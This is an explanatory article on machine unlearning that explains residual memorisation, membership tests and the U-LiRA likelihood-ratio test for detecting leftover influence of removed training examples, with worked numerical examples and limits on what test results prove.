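# Residual memorisation after machine unlearning and the U-LiRA test for detecting it

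## What unlearning promises and what can remain

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it. The examples to be removed are the forget set, the remaining training data are the retain set, and the resulting model is the unlearned model. Removing the influence of a photograph or a medical record is harder than deleting the stored copy, because training has used the record to adjust millions of numerical weights, none of which depends on that record alone. Residual memorisation is any information about a removed example that remains in the unlearned model but would not be in a model trained without the forget set. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) proposed U-LiRA, which tests for residual memorisation one example at a time.

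### Why developers remove training examples

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data. The right applies, for instance, when someone withdraws the consent that the processing relied on, or when the organisation processed the data unlawfully. It has exceptions, such as freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, described erasure as one of the GDPR rights people exercise most often.

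Article 17 does not mention trained models, but the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data from the training set may stay "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a form that someone could later extract. If a developer processed data unlawfully, an authority can order the erasure of that part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. In judging proportionality, the authority may consider whether the developer could correct the problem by retraining.

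Developers may also want to remove data that are outdated, wrongly labelled, poisoned by an attacker or harmfully biased. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) argues that success means something different in each case. A developer who wants to remove a bias would like the model never to reproduce the labels in the forget set, so the more errors it makes on that set the better. For privacy, which is the case U-LiRA addresses, the model's error on the forget set should match that of a model that never saw those examples.

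### Retraining, exact unlearning and inexact unlearning

The obvious way to remove an example's influence is to delete the example and train a new model from scratch on the retain set. This retrained model cannot have learned anything from the forget set, so it serves as the standard for every other method. But retraining a large model is expensive. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and a developer who honours erasure requests as they arrive would have to pay for retraining each time.

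Training is also random. The starting weights and the order of the data differ from run to run, so retraining twice gives two different models. Matching the retrained model therefore means matching the distribution of models that retraining could have produced. Comparing weights is a poor way to check this. Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, and Kurmanji and colleagues point to a theoretical result that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost identical weights. Researchers mostly compare outputs instead.

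Unlearning is exact if it provably matches retraining and inexact if it only approximates it. One exact scheme splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions, so that a removal request means retraining only the model whose part contained the example. Exact schemes tend to cost accuracy when the training set is small, or to work only for simpler classes of model. Inexact methods start from the trained model and adjust it, usually for far less computation than retraining, but mostly without a guarantee that anyone can apply to a large network. Five of them come up repeatedly in the experiments on U-LiRA:

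- Gradient ascent on the forget set runs training in reverse, changing the weights step by step so that the model's error on the removed examples goes up.
- Fine-tuning on the retain set continues ordinary training on the retained examples alone, on the theory that the influence of the others will fade.
- NegGrad+ does both at once, raising the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
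- SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced, trains a copy of the original model. It alternates between pushing the copy's predictions away from the original's on the forget set and keeping them close on the retain set, where it also continues ordinary training.
- l1-sparse unlearning fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty on the total absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them towards zero.

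Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB push the model away from the original model's behaviour on the forget set, rather than directly towards the retrained model's behaviour there. The person running the method decides how far to push.

### Memorisation and residual memorisation

In everyday use, memorising suggests storing a copy. The definition used in this field is narrower and easier to measure. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what he believed to be the first formal version, for models that assign labels to inputs. Take a training set S, a training algorithm A, and example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The label is the one that the dataset gives, which may be wrong. Then

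mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained by A on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h trained by A on S without example i]

where h is the trained model and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. In words: how much more often do models give this example its dataset label when it was in their training data?

Suppose a developer trains 100 models on a dataset that includes a blurred photograph of a dog, and 98 of them label it "dog". Of 100 models trained without the photograph, 30 label it "dog". The memorisation score is the difference between the two rates, 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. For a sharp, ordinary photograph of a dog, the figures might be 99 and 97, a score of 0.02, because models can learn to label it correctly from the other dog photographs in the dataset. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

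Feldman's explanation of memorisation matters for unlearning because it implies that even careful training produces it. Real datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of example, many of which appear only once. If a dataset contains a single bird photographed from an odd angle, there is no way to tell during training whether similar birds will turn up later or the picture is a useless outlier. Fitting both kinds of example is the best policy for accuracy, so a training procedure tuned for accuracy also memorises the outliers.

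Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, then measured how common memorisation is. Applying the formula to 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, because each example needs its own set of models trained without it. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. This estimates a slightly smoothed version of the score. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more. These were a mix of atypical and wrongly labelled images. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random, which fits the idea that much of this memorisation is useful.

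Residual memorisation is calculated with the same subtraction, but it compares unlearned models, rather than models trained on everything, with retrained ones. If 55 of 100 unlearned models still label the blurred dog correctly, against 30 of 100 retrained models, the difference is 0.25, down from the original 0.68. If only 5 of the unlearned models do, the difference is −0.25. The method has then made the models less likely to label the photograph correctly than models that never saw it, which is called over-forgetting.

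Feldman's score is computed by leaving out one example at a time, but an unlearned model should always be compared with a model retrained without the entire forget set. The difference matters when examples are similar. If the training data contains two near-identical photographs, both get low scores because leaving out one changes little while the other remains, but leaving out both may change a lot.

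Feldman and Zhang also ran an experiment that shows how easily traces survive, though they designed it to estimate memorisation scores with less computation. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, froze everything except its last layer, and then retrained only that layer many times on random subsets of the data. The method failed, with only 38 examples scoring above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. Leaving an image out of the last layer's training made almost no difference to the prediction, because the earlier layers had already learned from it. A developer who tried to unlearn an image by retraining the last layer without it would presumably leave most of the memorisation in place.

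### Why accuracy on the forget set is a poor guide

A model retrained without the forget set often still gets that set right, so wrong answers on it are not a reliable sign that unlearning has worked. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) took 40,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, set aside 5,000 at random as the forget set and trained a new model on the remaining 35,000. It classified 86.32% of the removed images correctly, about the same as its 85.91% on ordinary test images. The target for an unlearning method in that experiment is therefore about 86%, and a model that scored 10% would be much further from it than one that scored 90%.

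Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, found the same pattern in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. After one party left and the others retrained, the new model misclassified only a small part of the departed party's data. They conclude that unlearning should remove what was unique to the removed data and keep whatever the remaining data also support. This is hard to dispute if retraining is the standard, because a retrained model would learn the shared part again from the remaining data.

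An unlearned model can also have low accuracy on an example and still partly memorise it. Suppose a photograph of a cat was wrongly labelled "truck" in the training data. If retrained models answer "truck" 2% of the time and unlearned models do so 25% of the time, the unlearned models' accuracy against that label is low, but 23 percentage points of it exist only because the original model trained on the wrong label. Pushing accuracy down further can create another problem, because, as Kurmanji and colleagues note, an unusually poor result on one example can reveal that someone removed it. For privacy uses, they added a rewinding step to SCRUB that saves the model at intervals and then picks the version whose error on the forget set is closest to the final model's error on comparable examples from outside the training data.

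Unlearned models can match the average accuracy of retrained models on the forget set and still differ from them on individual examples. For example, retrained models might get half the examples right every time and the other half 40% of the time, for an average of 70%. Unlearned models that get every example right 70% of the time would match that average. Only an example-by-example comparison would show that they over-forget the first half by 30 points and retain 30 points too much on the second.

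Accuracy also loses information because it measures only whether the top answer was correct. Two models can both answer "dog", one with a probability of 99.9% and the other with 80%. If unlearned models typically give the first probability and retrained models the second, an observer could tell them apart even though their accuracy is the same.

### Membership tests

A membership test uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given example was in its training data. It is known in the literature as a membership inference attack because it began as a way for an outsider to learn, for example, that a patient's record was in a hospital's dataset. The EDPB's opinion lists it among the attacks a developer might test a model against, and adds that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

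To check unlearning, the tester runs the test on removed examples and on held-out examples, which come from the same source but were never in the training data. If unlearning has matched retraining, the two groups should look alike and the test should do no better than chance at telling them apart. If it does better, something still distinguishes the removed examples. Failure is harder to interpret, because the test may be weak.

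A test's performance can be described by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of removed examples that it flags as having been in the training data, and the false positive rate is the share of held-out examples that it flags wrongly. Making a test stricter lowers both. Suppose there are 1,000 examples of each kind, and a strict test flags 100 of the removed ones and 10 of the held-out ones. Its true positive rate is 10% at a false positive rate of 1%. Its overall accuracy is (100 + 990) / 2,000, or 54.5%, which looks close to guessing. But 100 of the 110 examples it flagged were in the training data, so the leak is serious for those people. Researchers therefore often report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate alongside accuracy, or in place of it. Similarly, the EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant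 for every person in the training data, so a low average likelihood is not enough.

Tests also differ in their decision rules. A population test applies one rule to all examples. Kurmanji and colleagues' version trains a classifier to distinguish half of the forget set from an equal number of held-out examples, using the unlearned model's loss (a measure of its error) on each example. It then scores the classifier on the other half of each group. A per-example test sets a separate rule for each example by training many shadow models, some with the example and some without, to learn what outputs to expect in either case.

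The difference matters because examples vary in difficulty. Models that never saw the sharp photograph of a dog might give the right answer a probability of 0.97, but only 0.20 for the blurred one. Suppose the unlearned model gives the blurred one 0.55. A population test that flags everything above 0.90 misses it, and wrongly flags the sharp photograph even when it was held out. A per-example test compares 0.55 with 0.20, which gives good reason to suspect that the blurred photograph still influences the model. Per-example tests need more computation because they require many shadow models, but Hayes and colleagues made U-LiRA a per-example test after finding that population tests miss leakage.

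## How the U-LiRA test is built

U-LiRA adapts LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack) and keeps nearly all of its method. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) presented LiRA in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* as a per-example membership test for models that have not undergone unlearning.

### The ratio of two likelihoods

A membership test has to choose between two hypotheses about a model. Either its training data included the example or they did not. Because training is random, each hypothesis corresponds to a whole distribution of models that training could have produced, Q_in with the example and Q_out without it. LiRA starts from the ratio

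Λ = p(f | Q_in) / p(f | Q_out)

where f is the target model and p is a probability density, which measures how readily each process produces a model like f. If Λ is 5, training with the example is five times as likely to produce such a model as training without it. The tester picks a threshold and flags the example when Λ exceeds it.

U-LiRA uses this ratio because of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933. The lemma states that, among all tests with the same false positive rate, the one that sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio has the highest true positive rate. A tester who can tolerate wrongly flagging 1% of held-out cases should therefore flag the outcomes with the highest ratio, because they add the most correct detections per error.

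The lemma assumes that the tester knows both distributions exactly. Nobody knows them exactly for a neural network, so the rest of LiRA is a series of approximations.

### One score in place of millions of weights

Estimating a density over millions of weights is hopeless. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the whole model with a single number that describes how it handles the example in question. They take p, the probability that the model gives to the example's dataset label, and rescale it:

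φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The result is the confidence score. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Probabilities below 0.5 give negative scores, so 0.1 becomes −2.2.

The rescaling makes the scores suitable for the next step, fitting a bell curve. Raw probabilities fit a bell curve poorly because they cannot go below 0 or above 1 and tend to pile up at one end. The ordinary training loss, −log p, is also lopsided. When Carlini and colleagues plotted all three quantities, only the rescaled score looked approximately normal. They observed this in the networks they trained, and no theorem guarantees it, though *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes such a transformation as common practice.

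The way the score is computed also affects the test's results. When a model is almost certain, p rounds to 1 and the computer loses the digits of 1 − p. Adding up the probabilities of all the wrong labels gives 1 − p more accurately. Carlini and colleagues found that the choice of score and how it is computed changed the true positive rate by orders of magnitude at low false positive rates, while a summary measure averaged over all thresholds stayed between 68% and 72%.

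Because the test reduces the model to one score, the lemma guarantees only that the ratio makes the best use of that score. The test cannot detect traces of the example elsewhere, in the weights or in the model's answers to other inputs.

### A Gaussian for each set of shadow scores

The tester trains the shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with the example and half without, records the score that each gives it, and fits a Gaussian, or normal distribution, to each set. That takes four numbers, a mean μ and a variance σ² for each side, and the ratio becomes

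Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

where s is the target model's score on the example and N(s; μ, σ²) is the height of the fitted curve at s.

Fitting a Gaussian lets the tester target lower false positive rates than counting how many shadow scores fall beyond s. With N shadow scores, counting cannot target a rate below 1/N, so 256 scores are too few for a rate of 0.1%. A fitted Gaussian extends past the most extreme observed score. By assuming this shape, Carlini and colleagues needed to train 400 times fewer models to match an earlier test that made no such assumption.

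They also measured how much each component added on CIFAR-10, using the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate. Using one loss threshold for all examples gave a rate of 0.0%. Giving each example its own threshold, estimated from shadow models, raised this to 1.7%. Rescaling the score raised it to 1.9%, and fitting Gaussians to 5.6%. Finally, querying the model on mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, like those it had seen in training, raised it to 8.4%. Hayes and colleagues trained their models without such copies, and they define U-LiRA with a single score per example.

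LiRA also has an "offline" form that takes less compute because it needs only the models trained without the example. It calculates the chance that such a model would score at least as high as the target, and flags the example when that chance is small. This works for ordinary training, which raises scores. It would be a poor basis for testing unlearning, because an over-forgotten example has an unusually low score, which a test for only high scores would miss.

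### The change for unlearning

An unlearned model fits neither of LiRA's hypotheses about a removed example. It did train on the example, but something happened to it afterwards. Hayes and colleagues therefore change the numerator. Write A for the training algorithm, U for the unlearning algorithm, D for a random dataset and z for the example. The two tests then use these models:

| | Models for the numerator | Models for the denominator |
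|---|---|---|
| LiRA | A(D with z) | A(D without z) |
| U-LiRA | U(A(D with z), z) | A(D without z) |

The "in" models of U-LiRA have learned the example and then unlearned it. The "out" models have never seen it, as before.

Suppose a photograph scores about 5 under models that trained on it and kept it, about 2.5 under models that trained on it and unlearned it, and about 1 under models that never saw it, each with a standard deviation of 1. The target model gives it 2.2. LiRA compares that score with curves centred on 5 and 1 and gets a ratio of 0.04, or odds of about 25 to 1 that the model never saw the photograph. A developer who relied on LiRA would conclude that unlearning had worked. U-LiRA compares the same score with curves centred on 2.5 and 1 and gets odds of nearly 2 to 1 that the model trained on the photograph and then unlearned it.

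If an unlearning method matched retraining perfectly, the two curves would coincide and the ratio would be 1 for every score. U-LiRA also works whether unlearning leaves the scores higher or lower than retraining does. If the method over-forgets and pushes the scores down to around −0.5, low scores become evidence that the photograph was removed.

### The algorithm line by line

Hayes and colleagues set out the procedure for a single example (x, y), where x is the input and y its label. The tester starts with the weights of the target model, written θ*, the algorithms A and U, the example, and a number of rounds T. Two empty lists are ready, O for the scores of unlearned models and Ô for those of retrained models. Each round has six steps:

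1. Draw a dataset D that includes (x, y).
2. Train a model on D. This is the original model, θᵒ.
3. Run the unlearning algorithm on θᵒ to remove (x, y). This gives the unlearned model, θᶠ.
4. Train another model from scratch on D without (x, y). This gives the retrained model, θʳ.
5. Compute the confidence score that θᶠ gives the example, and add it to O.
6. Compute the score that θʳ gives it, and add that to Ô.

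After T rounds the tester has T scores of each kind, and the shadow models have done their work. Four steps remain:

7. Fit a Gaussian to O, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and another to Ô, with mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂.
8. Compute the target model's own score on the example, o.
9. Calculate the membership probability, p_member = N(o; μ, σ²) / [N(o; μ, σ²) + N(o; μ̂, σ̂²)].
10. If p_member is above one half, predict that the example was in the training data. Otherwise, predict that it was not.

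The membership probability is Λ / (1 + Λ), where Λ is the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 gives a probability of one half. This formula treats the two hypotheses as equally likely before the tester looks at the score. A high probability is evidence that the model learned the example and then went through unlearning. Despite the word "membership", it does not show that the model retains the example as strongly as it did before unlearning.

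Step 3 removes a single example, but Hayes and colleagues used forget sets of 200 images in their image experiments, partly because some unlearning methods do much worse on very small sets. Following the steps literally for every image would also be infeasible in most cases, as *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) points out, so Hayes and colleagues trained a shared pool of models and ran unlearning on many random forget sets. For each image, they then picked 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. The second group had unlearned other images, so its reference distribution differs slightly from that of the freshly retrained models in step 4.

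### A worked example

In the photograph example, the scores in Ô after many rounds follow N(1, 1), a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and those in O follow N(2.5, 1). A typical model that never saw the photograph gives the right label a probability of 0.73, and a typical unlearned model gives it 0.92. The target model gives it 0.90, which corresponds to a score of 2.2.

The observed score is 0.3 below the removed mean and 1.2 above the held-out mean. The heights of the two curves there are

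N(2.2; 2.5, 1) = 0.399 × exp(−0.3² / 2) = 0.381

N(2.2; 1, 1) = 0.399 × exp(−1.2² / 2) = 0.194

The likelihood ratio is 0.381 / 0.194, or about 1.96, and the membership probability is 1.96 / 2.96, or about 0.66. The algorithm predicts, without much confidence, that the photograph was in the training data. If the tester had reason to think that only one candidate in ten was a removed example, the same ratio would give a probability of 0.18.

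The two curves for this photograph have the same spread, so they cross halfway between their means, at 1.75. If the tester meets equal numbers of unlearned and held-out models, the most accurate rule is to flag every score above 1.75 as coming from an unlearned model. This rule classifies about 77% of each group correctly, which is the best accuracy any test based on this score alone can achieve for this photograph.

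For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold has to rise to 3.33, because 1% of a Gaussian lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. Only about 20% of unlearned models score that high. The likelihood ratio at this threshold is about 10.6, which is far stronger evidence than the observed score of 2.2 provides, so the test does not flag the photograph.

These rates describe one photograph across many possible target models. A published rate usually pools many examples, each with its own pair of curves. To get a true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, the tester sets a single likelihood-ratio threshold for all the cases, which 1% of the held-out cases exceed.

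### Two earlier adaptations

Hayes and colleagues credit two earlier versions of this adaptation of LiRA. Kurmanji and colleagues, who developed SCRUB, described one of them, "LiRA-for-unlearning", in 2023. Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou co-wrote both papers, and the calculation is essentially the same in each. It fits one Gaussian for models that unlearned the example and another for models that never saw it, then compares the two likelihoods.

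The two groups differed mostly in how they used the test. Kurmanji and colleagues used it to compare how well unlearning methods resisted it. They trained 256 original models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each method on 10,000 forget sets per model, which gave them 256 scores of each kind for every image in one class. They then tested five target models for each method and plotted true positive rates against false positive rates. SCRUB with rewinding resisted the test best. Hayes and colleagues used the test to check the field's existing evidence. They compared it with the population tests used in earlier papers and examined how the results varied between images.

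Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023) arrived at "LiRA-Forget" at about the same time, in *In-Context Unlearning*. They were working with language models, and their unlearning method leaves the weights alone. It puts the removed examples into the prompt with changed labels, so that the model's answers resemble those of a model that never saw them. Their test also takes a different unit. Its hypotheses concern the model as a whole, which comes either from unlearning or from retraining, and there is one ratio for the entire forget set:

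Λ = (product of the likelihoods of all the removed examples' losses under unlearning) / (the same product under retraining)

The distributions were estimated with 10 shadow models, using forget sets of 1, 5, 10 and 20 examples. With a single example, the test is almost the same as U-LiRA. With more, multiplying the examples' ratios can give quite a different result. If ten examples each have a ratio of 1.2, none is suspicious alone, but their product is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. Conversely, if one badly unlearned example has a ratio of 4 and nine others have a ratio of 0.85, the product is 0.93, and the test as a whole points towards retraining. Multiplying also treats the scores as independent, which is doubtful when the removed examples resemble one another. The per-example version is more useful to a person who wants to know whether their own record is gone.

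### When the scores are not Gaussian

LiRA fits Gaussians to the scores because of what Carlini and colleagues observed in models after ordinary training. Unlearning algorithms change a model in other ways, and Hayes and colleagues warn, giving two cases, that these changes may reshape the scores so that a Gaussian fits badly.

In the first case, Hayes and colleagues constructed scores for the removed example that form two separate peaks, with nearly the same overall mean and variance as the held-out scores. Suppose half of the unlearned models score around −1 and half around 3, while the held-out scores form a single broad hump around 1. A score of exactly 1 is then strong evidence that the example was held out, because hardly any unlearned models score near 1. But a Gaussian is determined by its mean and variance, so the two fitted curves are almost identical and the likelihood ratio stays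 close to 1 for every score. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time in this case. Accuracy rose to nearly 80% when they replaced the Gaussians with kernel density estimates, which add together a small bump centred on each observed score and so can take whatever shape the data have.

The second case is a real CIFAR-10 image from the paper's experiments, with skewed scores and a long tail. The Gaussian version was right 50.1% of the time and the kernel version 55.6%. The gap is much smaller than in the constructed case, but it changes the conclusion, because a tester with only the Gaussian result would say that unlearning had worked perfectly on this image.

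Two cases show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. They suggest that a badly fitting curve makes leakage look smaller than it is when testers measure accuracy, because they try the rule on target models whose history they know and a bad fit wastes information. The membership probability has no such check. It is calculated directly from the fitted curves, so it can be too high or too low if they are wrong. Hayes and colleagues also note that anyone can easily give a model two-peaked scores without retraining it. A developer could in principle use this to pass the Gaussian version of the test.

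Kernel estimates need more data than Gaussian fits, and they are weakest in the tails, where a test at a low false positive rate operates. Of 128 held-out scores, only one or two lie in the top 1%. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) bases a later per-example test on kernel estimates, while *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses U-LiRA with two Gaussians and describes it as the strongest per-example test for unlearning to date. It is sensible to fit both Gaussians and kernel estimates, and to look at the shadow scores themselves, before trusting a result near 50%.

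### What the tester must know and be able to run

Hayes and colleagues use a game to define what the tester knows and has to decide. A challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set, and flips a fair coin to pick either a removed example or a held-out one. The tester receives the example and the unlearned model and has to say whether the example was removed or held out. To prepare a decision rule, the tester may use the data distribution, the training algorithm and the unlearning algorithm.

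The tester needs the example and its label, enough data of the same kind to train many shadow models, the architecture, the training settings, and the unlearning method with its own settings. The test needs only output probabilities from the target model, so a service that returns just its top answer would not be enough. It does not need the target's weights or a copy of the model from before unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues make the same assumption for their test, reasoning that a developer would normally release only the final model.

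Some of this knowledge can be approximate. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the shadow models' data had no overlap with the target's, although it detected fewer training examples when the data came from a different source. Using the wrong architecture from the same family weakened LiRA only slightly. For example, against one kind of network, using a smaller or larger version for the shadow models lowered the true positive rate from 5% to 4%. Wrong guesses about how the developer altered the training images weakened it the most.

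Those experiments involved no unlearning, and a wrong guess could matter much more here. In the worked example, suppose the tester's shadow models unlearn too gently, so their removed scores centre on 4 instead of the 2.5 that the developer's method would produce. The threshold moves from 1.75 to 2.5, and accuracy falls from 77% to about 72%. If the shadow models instead forget too much, with removed scores around −0.5, the tester will treat low scores as the sign of removal, and accuracy drops to about 39%, worse than guessing. *WARP* (2025) stresses that the shadow models must use the same unlearning algorithm and settings as the model under test, and calls U-LiRA an adaptive attack for that reason. Hayes and colleagues also discarded unlearning runs that failed the method's own success criteria, and a tester should do the same if the developer does.

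A developer checking its own model has all of this. An outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation, and an outsider using a public service would rarely have enough. Hayes and colleagues accept that the assumptions may be unrealistic for most real attackers, but argue that privacy is generally a worst-case property, so an evaluation should come as close as possible to the strongest possible attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) also gives the attacker 256 shadow models and data from the right distribution. But it does not let the attacker set the decision threshold using the target model's scores on its own training data, since anyone with that access would already know which examples the model was trained on.

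## What a positive or negative result means

Suppose a tester runs U-LiRA on many models, half of which unlearned a photograph and half of which never saw it, and the test correctly identifies which kind each model is 77% of the time. This is good evidence that the unlearning method does not match retraining. If the test is right only 50% of the time for a different method, the same as guessing, that is much weaker evidence that this method matches retraining, because a poor test would also get 50%.

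### No test can detect perfect unlearning

A test divides all possible models into those it flags and those it passes. Write S for the set of models that it flags for the photograph. The true positive rate is the probability that an unlearned model falls in S, and the false positive rate is the probability that a model which never saw the photograph does. If unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, these two probabilities are equal whatever S is. With equal numbers of each, the test's accuracy is

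(true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 = 1/2

Neither more computing power nor access to the weights would help the tester. The argument also covers anything the tester computes from the model, such as a confidence score, because a rule that flags models by their scores is still a rule about which models to flag.

A test that beats chance has found a real difference if the tester ran enough trials and the removed and held-out examples are comparable. With too few trials, luck could explain the result, since tossing a coin could easily give 52 right answers out of 100. If most of the removed photographs showed cats and most of the held-out ones showed trucks, a population test could separate them by subject, whether or not unlearning had worked. Naderloui and colleagues checked for this by training a classifier on the images alone, and it did little better than chance.

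The size of a positive result also gives a lower bound on how far apart the two distributions are. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap that any test could achieve between its true and false positive rates. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. In the photograph example the rates are 77% and 23%, so the distance is at least 0.54, and a better test might show that it is larger. A test with 50% accuracy shows only that the distance is at least 0, which is true of any two distributions.

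### Why chance-level accuracy proves little

A test can miss a difference because it uses the wrong decision rule. Suppose models that never saw the photograph have scores centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and unlearned models have the same centre but a standard deviation of 3. A rule that flags every score above 1 is right half the time. A likelihood-ratio rule flags scores more than about 1.6 from the centre on either side, and is right 74% of the time. U-LiRA would detect this difference because it fits a separate variance to each group. It can still miss differences in shape, as it did with the skewed CIFAR-10 image.

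A test that queries only the original image cannot detect a difference that appears only on altered copies, whatever decision rule it uses. For example, two groups of models might give the photograph's label the same spread of probabilities but respond differently to a slightly altered copy. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found something similar on CIFAR-10 in *The Unseen Threat*. When they changed the images very slightly, more than 7% of the removed examples showed what they call residual knowledge, meaning that unlearned models tended to recognise the altered copies more often than retrained models did.

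Trying the test on models before unlearning can show that it is too weak, but passing does not show that it will work after unlearning. In the image experiments of Hayes and colleagues, a population test did about as well as U-LiRA before unlearning and clearly worse after it. A negative result would rule out leakage only if the tester knew that no better test exists, and nobody knows that for a neural network.

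### The limit that a guarantee places on every test

A mathematical guarantee can do what a failed test cannot, which is to limit all tests at once. The usual form is (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which researchers borrowed from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person. Let U be a random unlearned model and R a random retrained model. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

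Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. Here ε limits how much more likely any outcome can become, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are 0, the distributions are identical and unlearning is exact. An unlearning method with a proof of this kind is known as certified.

Taking S to be the models that a test flags gives the limit directly:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

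Applying the exchanged inequality to the models that the test passes gives a second limit, which is the tighter one when ε is large:

1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true positive rate) + δ

With δ = 0, the two together allow the following:

| ε | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
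| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

A certificate with ε = 0.1 is therefore a strong promise, while one with ε = 5 permits almost perfect detection.

The same inequalities give a lower limit on ε when a test succeeds. In the photograph example, 77% accuracy means that ε is at least 1.2. The true positive rate of 20% at a 1% false positive rate raises that limit to 3.0, and the 5.6% that the same curves give at a 0.1% false positive rate raises it to 4.0. Results at low false positive rates can therefore rule out guarantees that are compatible with the test's overall accuracy. For two Gaussians with equal spreads and different centres, the ratio of true to false positive rate keeps growing as the false positive rate falls, so no finite ε is large enough unless δ is above 0.

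Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built an audit on this principle. They repeatedly trained and unlearned models, used a method related to LiRA to guess which batches of data each model had unlearned and which it had never seen, and calculated the smallest ε compatible with the number of correct guesses, at 95% confidence. This lower bound depends heavily on the number of runs. A simpler audit they ran for comparison could not raise it above 0 after ten runs, even with no mistakes, because ten runs leave the error rates too uncertain.

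Sarmasarkar and colleagues also report a negative result for model clipping, a certified method that adds noise while limiting the size of the weights. The audit estimated its ε at about 0, even when the method was set to guarantee only that ε was no more than 100,000, which is no protection. They say the method may unlearn far better than its proof guarantees, or the audit may be too weak to detect what remains. In simpler problems that are easier to analyse mathematically, they found a much smaller gap between the guaranteed ε and the measured one.

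### Detection caused by over-forgetting

A positive result does not show which way the unlearned model differs. The likelihood ratio compares how typical a score is of each group, regardless of which group scores higher.

In the photograph example, the scores of unlearned models followed N(2.5, 1) and those of models that never saw the photograph followed N(1, 1). Suppose the developer unlearns more aggressively, so that the scores of unlearned models follow N(−0.5, 1) instead. The centres are still 1.5 apart, so flagging every score below 0.25, where the curves cross, is still right 77% of the time, and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate remains about 20%. If the target model's score is −0.5, the likelihood ratio is about 3.1 and the membership probability is 0.75, so U-LiRA correctly predicts that the photograph was in the training data. But a typical unlearned model now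 gives the right label a probability of only 0.38, compared with 0.73 for a model that never saw the photograph.

When Hayes and colleagues unlearned random strings from a language model, the two groups of scores first overlapped and then swapped sides, and detection became easy again.

Residual memorisation and over-forgetting are both privacy failures for the person in the photograph, because either one lets an observer work out that the picture was in the training data. The developer needs to tell them apart because more unlearning would help with residual memorisation but make over-forgetting worse.

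Before calling a positive result residual memorisation, the tester should check the sign of the shift (the mean score of the unlearned models minus that of the retrained ones). The shift is +1.5 in the original case and −1.5 in the aggressive one. A positive result with a shift near zero suggests that the two score distributions differ in spread or shape, which could mean that some unlearning runs go too far and others not far enough. The tester has to check the sign for each example, because opposite shifts can cancel out in an average.

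### Two reference distributions

A shift in either direction may have nothing to do with the photograph, because unlearning can change a model's behaviour on all images, including ones it never saw. Whether a test counts this general change as a failure depends on its reference distribution, which can come from retrained models or from models that never saw the photograph but went through unlearning to remove other examples.

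Some definitions of certified unlearning compare the unlearned model with one produced from the retain set alone. A stricter definition compares it with the output of the same unlearning algorithm when there is nothing to remove. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) allows either comparison.

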